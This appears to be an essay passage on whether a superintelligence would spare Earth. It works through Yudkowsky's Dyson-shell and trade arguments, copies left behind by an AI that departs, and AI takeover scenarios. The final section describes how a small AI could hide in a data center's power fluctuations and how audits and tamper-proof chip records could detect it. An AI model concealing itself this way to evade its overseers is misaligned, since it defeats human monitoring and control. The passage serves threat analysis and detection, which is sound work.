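In the more plausible kind of departure, AIs move to the asteroids and beyond, but they might not leave Earth alone. In 2024, Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* disputed the argument that they would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large.

He imagined AIs surrounding the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of solar collectors that captures all its light. To keep people alive, they would have to leave a gap. The size of the gap is easy to work out. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance, *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth blocks a disk with an area of π*R*², where *R* is its radius. The Earth's share is therefore

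π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*².

For a radius of 6.4 million meters and a distance of 150 billion meters, this is about 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would also have to want to give it, and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who could use it. Similarly, the size of the solar system shows that an AI could spare the Earth by giving up a tiny share of the available resources, but not that it would have any reason to do so.

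One reply is that people could buy the sunlight they need by trading with the AIs. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the labor a country needs for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and cuts its less productive neighbor's from 50 to 45. But the calculation holds only if both countries continue to exist and keep their land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many owners sent them to slaughter because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay. To keep their sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AIs wanted than the AIs could produce with it themselves.

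An AI that sees people as harmless could also still harm them. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) suggests that an AI would not consider biological minds significant competitors for resources, because such minds are so rare. But builders don't consider ants competitors either, and they still destroy ant nests on construction sites.

The figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion also assumes that the AI already has the rest of the Sun's light. A new superintelligence in a data center would have none of it. The mines, chip factories, power stations and launch sites it needed to reach the asteroids would all be on Earth, so leaving the Earth alone at that stage could mean giving up nearly everything within reach. It would have plenty of energy here, since the sunlight that falls on the Earth would power about 180 million data centers the size of Colossus 2. But if it kept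 covering the ground and oceans with collectors, the result would be a disaster for people long before additional collectors stopped being useful to it.

Besides receiving sunlight, the Earth contains about half the mass of the solar system's four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted metal and silicon would give up much more than 4.5 parts in 10 billion by leaving it alone.

For these reasons, an AI planning to go to space might still use the Earth first. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a broader version of this view in their 2025 book. Their central claim, according to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. If they are right, the AI's long-term plans for space make little difference. The objection is weaker if companies have already built factories and data centers in space, as Moravec imagined, because an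 AI could then start from there. Even so, it could expand in space without giving up anything on Earth.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

If sparing the Earth really would take so little of a mature superintelligence's resources, it might do so even if it cared about people only slightly. One LessWrong commenter, discussing a copy of Yudkowsky's essay *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, readily agreed that superintelligences that don't care about us would not spare us any sunlight. The dispute is over whether they would care at all.

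An AI that devoted one billionth of its resources to human welfare would give up about twice as much as it would by leaving the gap in the Dyson shell. Yudkowsky himself points out that people could survive on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing food under lamps would take much more energy, since crops turn at most a few percent of light into food, but still far less than the gap would let through.

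Yudkowsky answers that something would have to cause an AI to have even this much concern. There are far more possible things to care about than an AI would have resources to support. If Arnault gave $77 to one random cause after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion of them, and any particular cause would probably get nothing. Yudkowsky also believes that developers don't know how to give an AI such concern reliably, and says that if they did, people wouldn't need to rely on the solar system being large.

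The comparison with random causes seems too pessimistic. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and reward them for being helpful to people, so it would be odd if the systems ended up with no interest in us at all. But an AI could have some interest in humans without caring whether they live freely on Earth. Moravec imagined superminds that occasionally thought about the human past and recreated it in simulations, and an AI like that could satisfy its curiosity without any living people. Schmidhuber's AIs are interested in life only until they understand it. An AI could also keep a few people in conditions they would never have chosen.

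The outcome also depends on how an AI would weigh a small concern for humans against its other goals. If it gave each goal a share of its resources, a billionth could be enough to spare humanity. If it put every bit of energy to whatever use it valued most, it could never act on a weak preference for humans. Nobody knows which approach a superintelligence would take. If the AI had to decide while it was still confined to the Earth, sparing people would take a much larger share of its resources, so its concern for them would also have to be much stronger.

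The astronomy shows that a mature superintelligence could be kind to people while giving up very little, but whether it would want to be depends on how developers train it.

### Copies and successors

If an AI left Earth peacefully, a copy would normally remain on the computer where it started, because software moves by copying. Schmidhuber expects AIs to travel by radio, which would mean transmitting a copy. To be gone from Earth entirely, the AI would have to delete every copy it left behind, including any backups its developers kept offline. Otherwise the developers could start it again.

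Even if a superintelligence deleted everything, the company that built it would still have its researchers and data centers. Yudkowsky imagines OpenAI building an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He writes that OpenAI "would call that a failure, and build a new AI after". If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Because nobody can sell a system that leaves, developers would presumably change their training methods until they had one that stayed and worked hard.

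The same selection that favors expanding civilizations would therefore apply on Earth. If nine out of ten superintelligences left, people would still have to live with the tenth. The AIs that left would make the world safer only if they also stopped anyone from building more, and an AI that did that would be controlling the human future. Yudkowsky instead prefers an international treaty to shut down superintelligence development everywhere.

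An AI wouldn't need to choose between the Earth and the stars. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. Colossus 2 would use that much electricity in about 13 hours. A real launch would take more, because no engine is perfectly efficient, but an AI with a few data centers could send part of itself to another star with little effect on its energy supply. Because leaving would take so little energy, an AI is more likely to leave, and less likely to have to give up anything on Earth to do so.

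### A mind that nobody can detect

An AI might instead stay and disappear from view. According to *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, one reason is that advanced AIs would regard detectable signs of intelligence as a poor use of resources. Gato-Rivera goes further with her "Undetectability Conjecture", part of a theory that advanced civilizations already occupy galaxies like ours without our noticing.

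The trouble with a perfectly hidden AI is that it predicts exactly what we would observe if there were no AI. Bayes's theorem makes the problem precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the AI exists / chance of the evidence if it doesn't).

If the AI is perfectly hidden, the two chances are always equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. Someone who starts out thinking there is one chance in a thousand that a hidden AI runs the economy should still think so after a lifetime of searching. Strange events can't raise the odds either. A believer who treats a minor failure in the economy as a sign of the AI is assuming that it sometimes slips up and is therefore not perfectly hidden.

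The idea that an AI is imperfectly hidden can be tested, because such an AI would usually leave something to find. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that an unauthorized AI is running in a data center, and has an audit that would find it nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

Ivliev admits that his quiet probes would also be hard to distinguish from nothing at all. But he lists places where old ones might survive, such as the Moon, asteroid surfaces and stable orbits, and says that a careful search that found nothing would be evidence against them. Astronomers have already looked for civilizations that would be easier to detect. Computers that use a lot of energy must give off a lot of heat, and a survey with an infrared space telescope found no galaxy in which a civilization was obviously capturing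 most of the starlight.

On Earth, a large AI would be much easier to find, because its chips, power supply and cooling all leave traces. Nobody could hide another data center like Colossus 2 the way Gibson's merged AI hides in the matrix. The traces would be there even if no human could follow the AI's thoughts.

A small AI could hide more easily. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows an intelligent machine to use very little power. Even a system that needed 10 kilowatts could go unnoticed among the ordinary fluctuations of a data center that uses nearly 100,000 times as much. Inspectors couldn't rely on power readings to find it, so they would need records of which programs each chip was running, stored where the AI couldn't change them.
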